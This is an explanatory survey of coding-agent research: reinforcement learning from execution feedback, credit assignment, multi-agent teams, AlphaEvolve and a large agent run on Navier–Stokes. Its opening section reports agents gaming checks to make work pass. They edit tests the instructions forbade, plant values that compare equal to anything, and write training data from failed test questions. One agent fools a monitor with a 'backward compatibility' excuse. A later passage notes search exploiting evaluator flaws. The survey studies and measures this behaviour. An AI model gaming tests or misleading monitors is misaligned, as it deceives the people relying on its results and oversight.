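Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* to separate cheating from honest mistakes. They changed the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written task, then told agents to follow the written task and, in the main experiments, to stop and report faulty tests. An agent can pass only by violating the written task, so its pass rate is its cheating rate.

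On real software bugs with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 in 50% and o3 in 49%. When the researchers instead changed a single expected value, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of the software tasks but only 2.9% of contest problems. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. OpenAI's models used more varied methods, including a value that counts as equal to any text and an equality check whose result changes after another comparison.

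The problem persists in newer models. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) counted 1.6 rule violations per run for GLM-5.2, 0.8 for Kimi K3, and 0.3 and 0.1 for two GPT models. GLM and Kimi nearly always wrote training data based on the test questions they had failed.

An earlier experiment by Zhao and colleagues measured how often an agent's visible score improved without any improvement in more realistic use. When agents optimised GPU programs, this happened in 84% of cases with Claude Opus 4.5, 81% with Gemini 3 Pro and 71% with GPT-5.1-Codex. These figures include legitimate optimisations that didn't carry over to a full workload.

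### What reduces it

*ImpossibleBench* also tested several countermeasures:

| Change | Effect on cheating | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Falls to nearly zero | Agents solve fewer ordinary tasks |
| Make the tests read-only | Falls, especially for Claude Opus 4.1 | Other exploits still work |
| Tell the agent to stop if a test is faulty | GPT-5 falls from 92% to 1% on contest problems | o3 still cheats 33% of the time |
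| Let the agent end the task by flagging it for a person | GPT-5 falls from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12% | Much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |

Hiding the tests works best against cheating, but it removes feedback that helps an agent solve tasks without cheating. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average success rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the cheating rate from 33% to 38%. The usual compromise is to make some tests public and keep the rest private.

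Adding visible tests had mixed results in *SpecBench*. On the database task, tests that combined features reduced the gap between visible and hidden scores from 35 points to 9, but on the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points. Asking agents to review their own work for exploits was also unreliable. When agents did this after every jump in the visible score, the rate of hollow improvements fell from 79% to 59% for GPU programs but rose from 44% to 65% on another set of optimisation problems.

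A second model can look for cheating in the record of a run. In *ImpossibleBench*, such monitors caught 86% to 89% of cases on contest problems but only 42% to 65% in larger projects. In one missed case, the task was to replace outdated database settings. The agent gave the old settings priority, as the altered test required, and the monitor accepted its explanation that this preserved "backward compatibility".

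## Can models be trained to use execution feedback?

Training can make a model much better at repairing its programs. Without this training, models often resubmit a failed program almost unchanged, and many do no better by repairing programs than by sampling new ones independently on the same budget. In the clearest experiment, training a model on whole repair conversations raised its score on contest problems by more than 12 points. In several later experiments, however, much of the gain came from better first programs rather than better repairs.

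### Practising on whole conversations

Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama models on the repair loop itself in *RLEF* (reinforcement learning from execution feedback). Each practice run is an ordinary repair conversation in which the model writes up to three programs and receives feedback from the public tests. Once a program passes those tests or the model has used all three attempts, the software runs the private tests and assigns a reward.

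In the terms of reinforcement learning, this is a decision process. The state is the conversation so far, and the action is the model's next response. The rewards are:

- +1 if the final program passes every test, public and private;
- −1 if it fails any of them;
- −0.2 for each response without valid code, because in early experiments the model sometimes wrote invalid code before its final attempt.

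The feedback contains the expected outputs of the public tests, so a model rewarded on those tests alone could learn to copy the outputs into its program. The private tests are meant to prevent this. A further penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

Most of the reward arrives only at the end, so a second network estimates at each turn how much reward to expect from there. The update depends on the difference between the actual and the expected reward:

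Aₜ = (total reward from turn t onwards) − V(conversation up to turn t)

Suppose the estimate V after a failed first program is −0.4. If the second program passes every test, A is 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, and the update makes every token of that program more likely. If the conversation ends in failure, A is −1 + 0.4 = −0.6, and the update makes those tokens less likely. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 16.0% with one estimate per turn, compared with 13.7% with one per token.

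Training the 8B model took about 20 hours on 288 GPUs. Training the 70B model took about the same time on 2,304 GPUs, or roughly 46,000 GPU-hours.

### What changed after training

The table shows the percentage of CodeContests problems solved when the model may write three programs and submit one.

| Model | Independent samples, before | Repair, before | Independent samples, after | Repair, after |
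|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2 | 27.5 | 30.3 | 40.1 |

Training raised the 70B model's score with repair by 12.6 points, or about 21 of the 165 problems. (The paper's text sometimes gives the final score as 38.0%, which would make the gain 10.5 points.) Repair's lead over independent samples grew from about one point to almost ten. The 8B model's independent samples got worse after training, so its whole improvement depends on the repair loop.

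Practice on contest problems explains only part of this. When Gehring and colleagues trained the 70B model on single programs without feedback, it scored 32.9% with repair.

In one conversation, the trained 70B model had to find the largest remainder a mod b for whole numbers with l ≤ b ≤ a ≤ r. Its first program printed half of r, which gave 13 instead of 12 for l = 8 and r = 26. Its second tried every b, which is correct but would have taken about two minutes on one test case, so it hit the time limit. The third printed the remainder when r is divided by the first whole number above r/2 (26 mod 14 = 12) and passed all the tests. The feedback covered two kinds of failure, a wrong answer and a timeout, and fixing the timeout required a new algorithm, which untrained models seldom try.

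The results are less clear on HumanEval+, which has easier problems. The 70B model's score with repair rose from 75.0% to 80.4%, but its score with independent samples also rose by 5.4 points, so it had learned to write better programs but not to make better use of feedback. The 8B model did learn to use feedback, as its score with repair went from 1.4 points below its score with independent samples to 2.0 points above.

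The gain is also smaller when the model can make many attempts. When the 70B model could write 100 programs and submit ten, training raised its score by only 4.2 points, from 50.3% to 54.5%. Gehring and colleagues suspect that training reduced the variety of the model's output, as reinforcement learning often does. If separate conversations lead to similar programs, extra attempts are less likely to solve a problem that earlier ones did not.

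### Does the trained model read the feedback?

A model could improve its score in this loop by writing three very different programs, without reading the test results. To check whether this was happening, Gehring and colleagues replaced the feedback with results from a faulty solution to an unrelated problem. They still ended the conversation when a program passed the real public tests.

The trained models repaired far fewer programs when given the wrong feedback, so they do use it. The chance that a single conversation ended in a correct program fell, and the drop grew with the number of turns. But the chance that at least one of ten conversations succeeded fell only slightly. With meaningless feedback, the models apparently fell back on trying one plausible program after another. Some of the benefit of training therefore comes from making larger changes between attempts, regardless of the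 feedback.

Feedback also mattered during training. An 8B model trained with only a request to try again scored 10.9%, hardly better than the untrained model. This comparison slightly exaggerates the effect of feedback, because that model always had to write three programs and could replace a correct one with a wrong one.

### Copying successful repairs

An approach that takes less compute is to collect conversations that ended in a correct program and fine-tune a model to imitate them. Gehring and colleagues generated 100 conversations per training problem with the 70B model and kept the 313,639 successful ones. Fine-tuning on the final program in each conversation slightly lowered both models' scores, to 27.2% for the 70B model and 10.0% for the 8B model. Adding a few such conversations to the prompt lowered the 70B model's score to 20.3%.

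Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025) had similar results with Llama 3.1 8B in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*. After they fine-tuned the model on its own successful conversations, its score with repair fell from 58.9% to 57.7% on MBPP and from 60.4% to 59.8% on HumanEval.

However, Zheng and colleagues raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on CodeContests from 24.1% to 29.7% with the same basic approach. They used reasoning prompts to generate the conversations, then deleted the prompts from the training data, so the model learned to reason without them. The trained model also beat the 27.7% that the untrained model reached with the prompts. With 300 programs and 100 submissions, its score rose from 56.2% to 61.1%, so the training doesn't seem to have reduced the variety of its programs.

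The likely reason for the difference is that the reasoning prompts produced better conversations than the model would have had by itself, which gave it something new to imitate. (The experiments used different temperatures, so the 29.7% isn't directly comparable with RLEF's 40.1%.)

Training a separate repair model also did worse than RLEF. To train it, Gehring and colleagues paired 1.48 million failed programs with randomly chosen correct solutions to the same problems. An 8B model trained on single programs scored 12.6% with the repair model's help, compared with 16.0% for RLEF. A random correct solution may have little in common with the failed program, so these pairs probably taught the model to replace programs more than to repair them.

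### Which attempt deserves the credit?

If a second program succeeds, the failed first one may have helped by revealing an edge case, or it may have contributed nothing. Training methods differ in how they reward the failed program.

Jain and colleagues argue that there is no need to trace credit across turns. Whether a program is correct depends only on the problem and the program, and a perfect programmer could write a correct one at any turn, no matter what came before. They call this property one-step recoverability. It means that each turn can have its own target, so training becomes imitation. Their method, μCode, repeats four steps:

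1. The model generates repair conversations.
2. A second model, the verifier, learns from the test results to score programs.
3. For each problem, the verifier picks the best program from all the conversations.
4. The model learns to write that program at every turn of every conversation about the problem.

When the model is in use, it writes five candidates per turn, and the verifier chooses which one to run. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with Llama 3.1 8B within three turns.

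| Model | MBPP, one candidate | MBPP, five candidates | HumanEval, one candidate | HumanEval, five candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.9 | 68.1 | 60.4 | 61.2 |
| μCode | 62.3 | 68.8 | 57.9 | 62.2 |

With five candidates, μCode's lead is at most one point. The extra candidates and the verifier helped more than training the model did, at least on MBPP. A 1B model gained more, rising from 34.3% to 41.7% on HumanEval with five candidates. One weakness may be that the target in step 4 is the same whatever the feedback was, so training does little to teach the model to use the feedback.

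*ReVeal* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write programs and verify them, improving both skills together. The model alternates between the two tasks and receives feedback from running the results. The paper reports that answers kept improving for up to 19 turns.

*MURPHY* (2025) passes credit backwards, using a popular training method called GRPO. For each prompt, GRPO generates a group of responses and scores each one against the others:

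A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one of four programs passes and receives a reward of 1 while the others receive 0, the passing program gets a score of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. This scoring replaces the second network that RLEF needs to estimate expected rewards.

MURPHY extends GRPO over two turns. It generates eight programs per problem, then eight revisions of each one that failed, for up to 72 programs in all. A program's own reward can be the share of tests it passes. A failed program also gets credit for its revisions, under one of two rules. The invented example below uses four revisions per program.

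| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests passed | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Share passed by its revisions | 1.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Credit under the best-revision rule | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Credit under the averaging rule | (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.3 | (0.4 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.45 |

The best-revision rule favours A because one of its revisions solved the problem. This rule worked better in the tests, by about one point with Qwen3-1.7B on HumanEval and by ten with OLMo 2 7B. But it gives a failed program with one successful revision as much credit as a program that was correct immediately, and one of eight revisions may succeed by luck.

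*MURPHY* also compares the methods on LiveCodeBench, using the small model Qwen3-4B. The row for plain GRPO shows results for training that rewards every program in a conversation according to the final outcome.

| Training | Medium, 1 turn | Medium, 5 turns | Hard, 1 turn | Hard, 5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3 | 61.7 | 10.8 | 19.2 |
| Plain GRPO | 47.9 | 60.6 | 11.1 | 19.1 |
| μCode | 52.8 | 63.2 | 12.0 | 20.1 |
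| ReVeal | 46.5 | 61.6 | 11.4 | 19.1 |
| MURPHY | 51.1 | 67.6 | 14.3 | 24.3 |

MURPHY did best after five turns, but much of its lead over the untrained model was already there after one. On medium problems, the lead was 5.8 points after one turn and 5.9 after five. Training also improved repair a little. The trained model had fewer failures left to fix, and they were probably harder, but between the first and fifth turns it solved about 34% of the medium problems it had first failed, compared with 30% for the untrained model. On hard problems, the figures were 12% and 9%.

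The comparison comes from MURPHY's developers, and ReVeal used its own prompts and software. Training ReVeal took about 23 hours, compared with 11 for MURPHY on the same hardware. MURPHY's gain over the untrained model shrinks as models get stronger. With three turns on MBPP, the gain was 10.1 points for OLMo, 8.1 for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.4 for Qwen3-4B.

The number of programs also grows quickly with the number of turns. With eight revisions of every failure, a third turn could bring the total to 584 per problem. Training only on the groups of revisions with the most varied rewards cut the time per training step by 21% and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The software still had to generate and run all the programs, so the time saved came entirely from updating the model.

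### Credit for partly correct programs

When a model is rewarded only for passing every test, the programs in a group often all fail or all succeed. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, so the model learns nothing from these groups. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Binary* that this happened in 60% to 70% of groups when they trained Qwen3-8B.

When the model was rewarded for the share of tests it passed, it scored 29.4% on one set of contest problems, compared with 31.6% when it was rewarded only for passing every test. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower score to the large number of easy tests. For 53% of the problems in TACO, more than 90% of the tests were so easy that the model's programs passed each one over 80% of the time before training.

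Suppose a problem has nine easy tests and one hard one. A program that passes only the easy tests gets a reward of 0.9, while a program that passes the hard test but fails two easy ones gets 0.8. The reward is therefore higher for the program that misses the difficult part of the problem.

Their method, VeRPO, gives each test a weight of roughly

w = e^(−αρ) / N

where ρ is the share of the model's programs that pass the test, N is the number of tests of similar difficulty, and α controls how strongly the reward favours hard tests. Even without the difficulty term, the nine easy tests would together count about as much as the single hard one. The first program would then get about 1.0 and the second 7/9 + 1, or about 1.8.

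VeRPO adds this reward to the all-or-nothing one and scored 40.4% on the same contest problems. Across six benchmarks, it beat the all-or-nothing reward by an average of 3.1 points in multi-turn training. Partial credit accounts for only part of the gain on the contest problems, because a version without it scored 34.7%. VeRPO also gives a smaller final reward to conversations that need more turns, which may explain the rest.

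As in plain GRPO, every program in a conversation receives the same credit or blame for the final outcome, so a failed first program still gets credit if a later one succeeds. The partial credit, however, depends only on a program's own test results. Wang and colleagues reason that this credit need not be passed back from later turns because each turn produces a complete program.

### Does training on repair weaken the first attempt?

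When success on the third attempt earns the same reward as success on the first, training only weakly favors getting the first attempt right. The effect on first attempts varies between models and methods. RLEF improved the 70B model's independent samples but made the 8B model's worse. On HumanEval, plain GRPO over two turns lowered Qwen3-1.7B's first-attempt score from 74.2% to 70.3%, while MURPHY raised it to 79.7%.

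The GPU maker Moore Threads addressed this problem when it trained a model to write GPU programs, as Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MusaCoder*, describe. Each practice conversation has up to three turns and earns

R = 0.75 × (first score) + 0.25 × (best score) + bonus for early success

A program that doesn't run, or gets everything wrong, scores −1, and a correct one scores at least 1. If the first attempt scores −1 and the second scores 1, the conversation earns −0.75 + 0.25 = −0.5 before the bonus. A correct first attempt earns at least 1, and three complete failures earn −1. A reward based only on the best score would treat success on the second attempt the same as success on the first.

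The larger MusaCoder model, with 27 billion parameters, wrote correct programs in 88.6% of single attempts on the KernelBench test, compared with 77.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. When trained with the ordinary multi-turn reward, without the emphasis on the first attempt, it scored 83.5%, up from 79.4% before reinforcement learning. The ordinary reward therefore seems to have limited the improvement rather than made the model worse.

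Most of MusaCoder's improvement came before reinforcement learning. The base model, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 35.6%, and fine-tuning raised that to 79.4%. The fine-tuning data included repair conversations, in which the model learned only from the last response and treated the earlier attempts as context, so it wouldn't learn to imitate failed programs. These conversations were one part of a large mixture, and Cheng and colleagues didn't measure their separate contribution.

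MusaCoder's multi-turn stage also updates the model only on its first response. Later turns affect the reward but don't directly teach the model to repair programs. MusaCoder trains repair separately. When all eight programs for a problem fail, it sometimes turns one of them and its error report into a new training problem, and the model learns from its whole response. Without this repair training, the final score fell from 88.6% to 83.2%, even though the test measured only first attempts. Training on repair can therefore improve the programs a model writes before it sees any feedback.

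## What happens when several agents work with execution feedback?

In these training experiments, each model repaired its own programs. The case for having many agents share a task is stronger when software can check their results, because only one agent then has to succeed. In a vote, an agent with the right answer loses if most of the others agree on a wrong one, and in a debate it has to persuade them.

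Suppose each agent independently finds the right answer 5% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 30% of the time. A vote among 20 agents will nearly always choose the wrong answer. But at least one of the 20 is right 64% of the time, and a perfect check would find that answer. With 100 agents, at least one is right more than 99% of the time.

When the check is unreliable, extra agents help only up to a point. If 5% of answers are right and all of them pass, but 2% of wrong answers also pass, then 1.9% of all answers are wrong and pass. An accepted answer is right 72% of the time, whether there are 20 agents or 2,000.

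### Many attempts, repair and selection

*S\** combines independent attempts with repair, then uses execution again to choose among the programs:

1. The model writes 16 programs independently.
2. Software runs each one on the public tests, and the model repairs failed programs for up to two rounds.
3. The model writes new test inputs. The software runs every program on them and groups programs that give the same outputs.
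4. For each pair of groups, the software takes one program from each. The model writes inputs meant to make the two behave differently, sees what they do and picks the better one.
5. The final program is a random member of the group that wins the most comparisons.

The later steps are necessary because public tests are scarce. CodeContests has an average of two per problem, compared with 202 private ones.

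The table shows the percentage of 511 LiveCodeBench problems solved. The vote also uses execution, because it picks a program from the largest group with matching outputs.

| Model | Single program | Vote of 16 | Repair of one program | S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 29.4 | 40.5 | 39.9 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 47.4 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 70.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.9 | 46.6 | 51.7 | 61.3 |
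| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 69.1 | 75.8 | 70.1 | 85.7 |
| o1-mini | 76.5 | 81.6 | 79.9 | 85.3 |

S* won every comparison, but with a much larger budget. It can write 48 programs per problem, and choosing among them takes further model calls. The vote used 16 programs and the repair chain at most three.

Smaller experiments suggest that the extra attempts contributed more than the repairs. Sampling 32 programs instead of one from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview raised its score from 50% to 80% when a perfect selector chose among them. With eight samples, two rounds of repair raised the model's score only from 72.6% to 74.2%.

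Selecting programs with the pairwise comparisons gave an average of 57.5% across four models, compared with 53.8% for picking any program that passed the public tests. The paper's finding that ordinary model-written tests don't help is based on a printed average of 53.1%. However, its scores for the four models average 55.3%, so such tests probably helped a little.

A system can choose between programs without using a model. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, generate the inputs by fuzzing, which automatically and repeatedly varies them to reach new parts of a program. They compare the programs' behaviour without further model calls, and report matching or outperforming earlier methods while using a fraction of the time and tokens.

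### Programmers, testers and reviewers

Other systems give agents different jobs. *MapCoder* (2024) uses four agents for contest problems: one recalls related problems, one plans, one writes the program and one debugs it. AlphaCodium (2024) revises a program in stages against the public tests and tests that the model writes. In AgentCoder, an earlier system that *PromptResponse* (2026) describes, one agent writes the program and another independently writes the tests. This could keep the first agent's misreading of the problem out of the tests, unless both agents misread it the same way.

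These designs combine execution with a division of labour, so a higher score doesn't show which one helped. *S\** tested one component separately by adding model-written tests to the repair stage, as AlphaCodium does. Across three models, the added tests didn't consistently improve results over the public tests alone.

*An Evaluation of Role-Based Multi-Agent Code Generation on Repository-Scale Problems* (Donato, Hagar-Dent and colleagues, 2026) tested agent roles on larger tasks. GPT-5 had to recreate 12 Java projects from written requirements, either alone or as a team with a planner and several specialised programmers. In one version of the team, a reviewer compared the code with the requirements and sent back a list of omissions, up to ten times.

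| | GPT-5 alone | Team without review | Team with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes that compile | 31% | 22% | 40% |
| Original behaviours that the code appears to cover | 61% | 55% | 78% |
| Average cost per project | $0.20–0.28 | $0.71–1.40 | $0.56–1.05 |
| Average time | 17–24 min | 52–108 min | 42–76 min |

Dividing the work without review lowered both scores. Review more than made up for this, but most of the code still didn't compile. A model read the code to judge which behaviours it covered. The reviewer never compiled or ran anything, though a compiler would immediately report many of the remaining faults, such as missing imports and mismatched function calls. The experiment doesn't show whether the team would beat a single agent with a compiler, and GPT-5 alone also had no chance to revise its work.

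*An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (Ren, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of organising agents to build web applications, including a pipeline, teams divided by feature, and testers that try to break the others' work. An automatic grader tried out each running application and returned itemised comments for up to three rounds.

On a messaging application, the ten GPT-5.5 teams averaged 66 points out of 100 after the first round and 89 after the third. Their best scores ranged only from 86 to 96, so another round of work with feedback seems to have mattered more than how the team was organised. The most successful team, which used adversarial testers, was also the cheapest, at $138 compared with $302 for the most expensive. Organisation mattered more with DeepSeek v4 Pro, whose best scores ranged from 43 to 90. The same grader supplied the feedback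 and the score, which probably exaggerates the improvement between rounds. All ten teams used several agents, so the comparison can't show whether one agent with the same feedback would have done as well.

For a smaller job, automated code review, *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026) reports that single agents are more cost-efficient than teams.

### Evolving programs by score

Some tasks have a score instead of a pass mark. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses the score to decide which programs to develop further. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied it to 67 mathematical problems. It works like this:

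1. A person writes an evaluator, which runs a program and gives it a score.
2. The software picks some of the better programs found so far and shows them to a language model.
3. The model writes modified versions.
4. The evaluator scores these, the better ones join the population, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.

One possible task is to find a network of 50 points with as many links as possible and no loops of three or four links. AlphaEvolve usually evolves programs that search for such a network, rather than programs that construct it directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best network so far. A single slow model call can therefore produce a program that quickly searches through millions of networks.

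Unlike in Recursive Self-Aggregation, a good program is kept because of its score, even if the model wouldn't have chosen it. The system matched the best known results on most of the 67 problems and improved on several.

The team also varied the number of parallel threads from 2 to 20 on one problem. With 20 threads, AlphaEvolve beat the best published result much sooner but made more model calls in total. One likely reason for the extra calls is that parallel threads can't build on results that the others haven't finished yet.

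Weak models can be useful in this kind of search. On the same problem, a model that cost about a thirtieth as much per output token as the stronger one needed roughly twice as many calls, but it beat the published result for a few dollars. Some runs that mixed in a cheap model did better than runs with only the stronger one, perhaps because of the added variety. When a model merges answers, weak proposals can make the result worse, but here the evaluator discards bad programs, so weak proposals mostly waste computation. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate solutions.

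The search also exploits flaws in the evaluator. When an evaluator checked a condition such as positivity only at selected points, AlphaEvolve sometimes found solutions that violated it elsewhere. Human advice also made a large difference. On one problem, telling the system that a better construction was possible led it to constructions it had missed without the hint.

### Which tasks gain from a team?

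*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with teams on six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the software joins their outputs. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns and checks the work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with each other. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also allows some discussion between the other agents. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved on five of the benchmarks.

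| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench) | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |

In financial analysis, one agent can read company filings while another looks at news and regulation and a third assesses the effect on operations. The Minecraft tasks don't divide naturally like this. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the materials and crafts the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting, although only the third agent was necessary.

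Teams also gained little on programming tasks. On SWE-bench, every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, a single agent solved 34%, an independent team 35% and a centralised team 28%. Each model attempted only 20 tasks per benchmark with each design, so small differences could be due to chance.

These results are compatible with those of S*. The independent teams didn't use voting or tests to select one of their outputs, so they missed the main advantage of parallel attempts at a task whose answers can be checked.

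The study describes all the systems as having equal token budgets, but its figures make this doubtful. Single agents and hybrid teams had similar average success rates (46.6% and 45.2%), yet single agents had five times as many successes per token, so the hybrid teams must have used far more tokens. The hybrid teams also averaged 44 turns per task, compared with seven for a single agent. If teams did have more compute, their losses on several tasks are even more striking and their gains on financial analysis are less so.

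Kim and colleagues suggest that teams stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of tasks. The results on SWE-bench and Minecraft fit this, but the decentralised team gained three points on office tasks, where a single agent already solved 63%. The effect is also no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis that accounts for having only six benchmarks.

### How errors spread

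The study's most dramatic numbers concern errors. By analysing records of the agents' work, Kim and colleagues estimated how much extra work followed from failures of coordination, with a single agent as 1:

| Team | Error amplification |
|---|---|
| Independent | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 4.4 |

Independent agents never communicate, so no one catches a mistake before it reaches the combined output. In a centralised team, the orchestrator can catch it, and in a decentralised team the other agents can.

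Measured by failed tasks, the factors are only about 1.1 to 1.3, so the factor of 17.2 doesn't mean that independent teams failed 17 times as many tasks. The larger factors also didn't help predict success once the analysis included other measures, such as efficiency.

Agents working alone forgot or left out relevant information at a rate of 16% to 25%, compared with 8% for agents with an orchestrator. Coordination errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, were most common in hybrid teams, at a rate of 12.4%, compared with 1.8% in centralised teams.

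### Anthropic's research system

Web research can also suit a team because several agents can follow different leads at once. In a June 2025 post, Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent divides a question among other agents that search in parallel. Anthropic reported that the system outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test (quoted in Willison, 2025).

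The system also used far more tokens. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool*, agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. Epoch AI's *why future ai agents will be trained to work together* attributes many such improvements to the additional tokens. Anthropic's own analysis of BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, supports this. Token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, according to daniel-guooo's *Multi-Agent Systems Are Really About Designing Parallel Work*.

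So the 90.2% gain wasn't measured at matched compute. But a single agent can't always make good use of four times as many tokens, because its context fills up and it has to follow leads one at a time. Anthropic also warned that most coding tasks offer fewer opportunities for parallel work than research does, which agrees with the SWE-bench results. Searching gives agents new information, but unlike a good set of tests, it doesn't show whether their conclusion is right.

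### Ten thousand agents and a proof

In the largest published example of agents working together, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in September 2026. They proved that the equations of fluid motion allow speeds to grow without limit in a finite time, even if the fluid starts at rest and the force on it is smooth.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) outlines how the agents shared the work. They worked in groups and could message other members of their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite.

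Groups also worked on easier problems. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and put this solution in their prompts. Later, the researchers used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received these insights and had about 10,000 agents working at the same time.

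The agents finished the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean. Quanta Magazine reports that this check gives mathematicians confidence in the result. The check also means the other agents didn't have to agree with the proof. But OpenAI describes it as a final stage, so during the search the agents probably relied mostly on their own reasoning and on calculations to decide which partial results to trust.

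Work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. If 10,000 agents did all of it, each agent averaged 270 messages and 13 million tokens. A full debate, in which each of these agents messages every other agent, would take about 100 million messages per round. The agents therefore probably read only a small share of one another's work, though one message may have had many readers.

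OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculates that the 300 billion output tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million at that price, but the agents ran on a stronger internal model whose cost is unknown.

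Working in parallel clearly saved time, since a single agent writing 100 tokens per second would need about 41 years to write 130 billion tokens. But OpenAI reports no run with fewer agents and the same total number of tokens, so it is unclear how much the number of agents contributed to finding the proof. Its effect is also hard to isolate because the agents received a solution to a related problem, researchers passed ideas between groups, and a better version of the model replaced the original partway through. OpenAI had started the project after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, which may have encouraged it to spend so much on the attempt.
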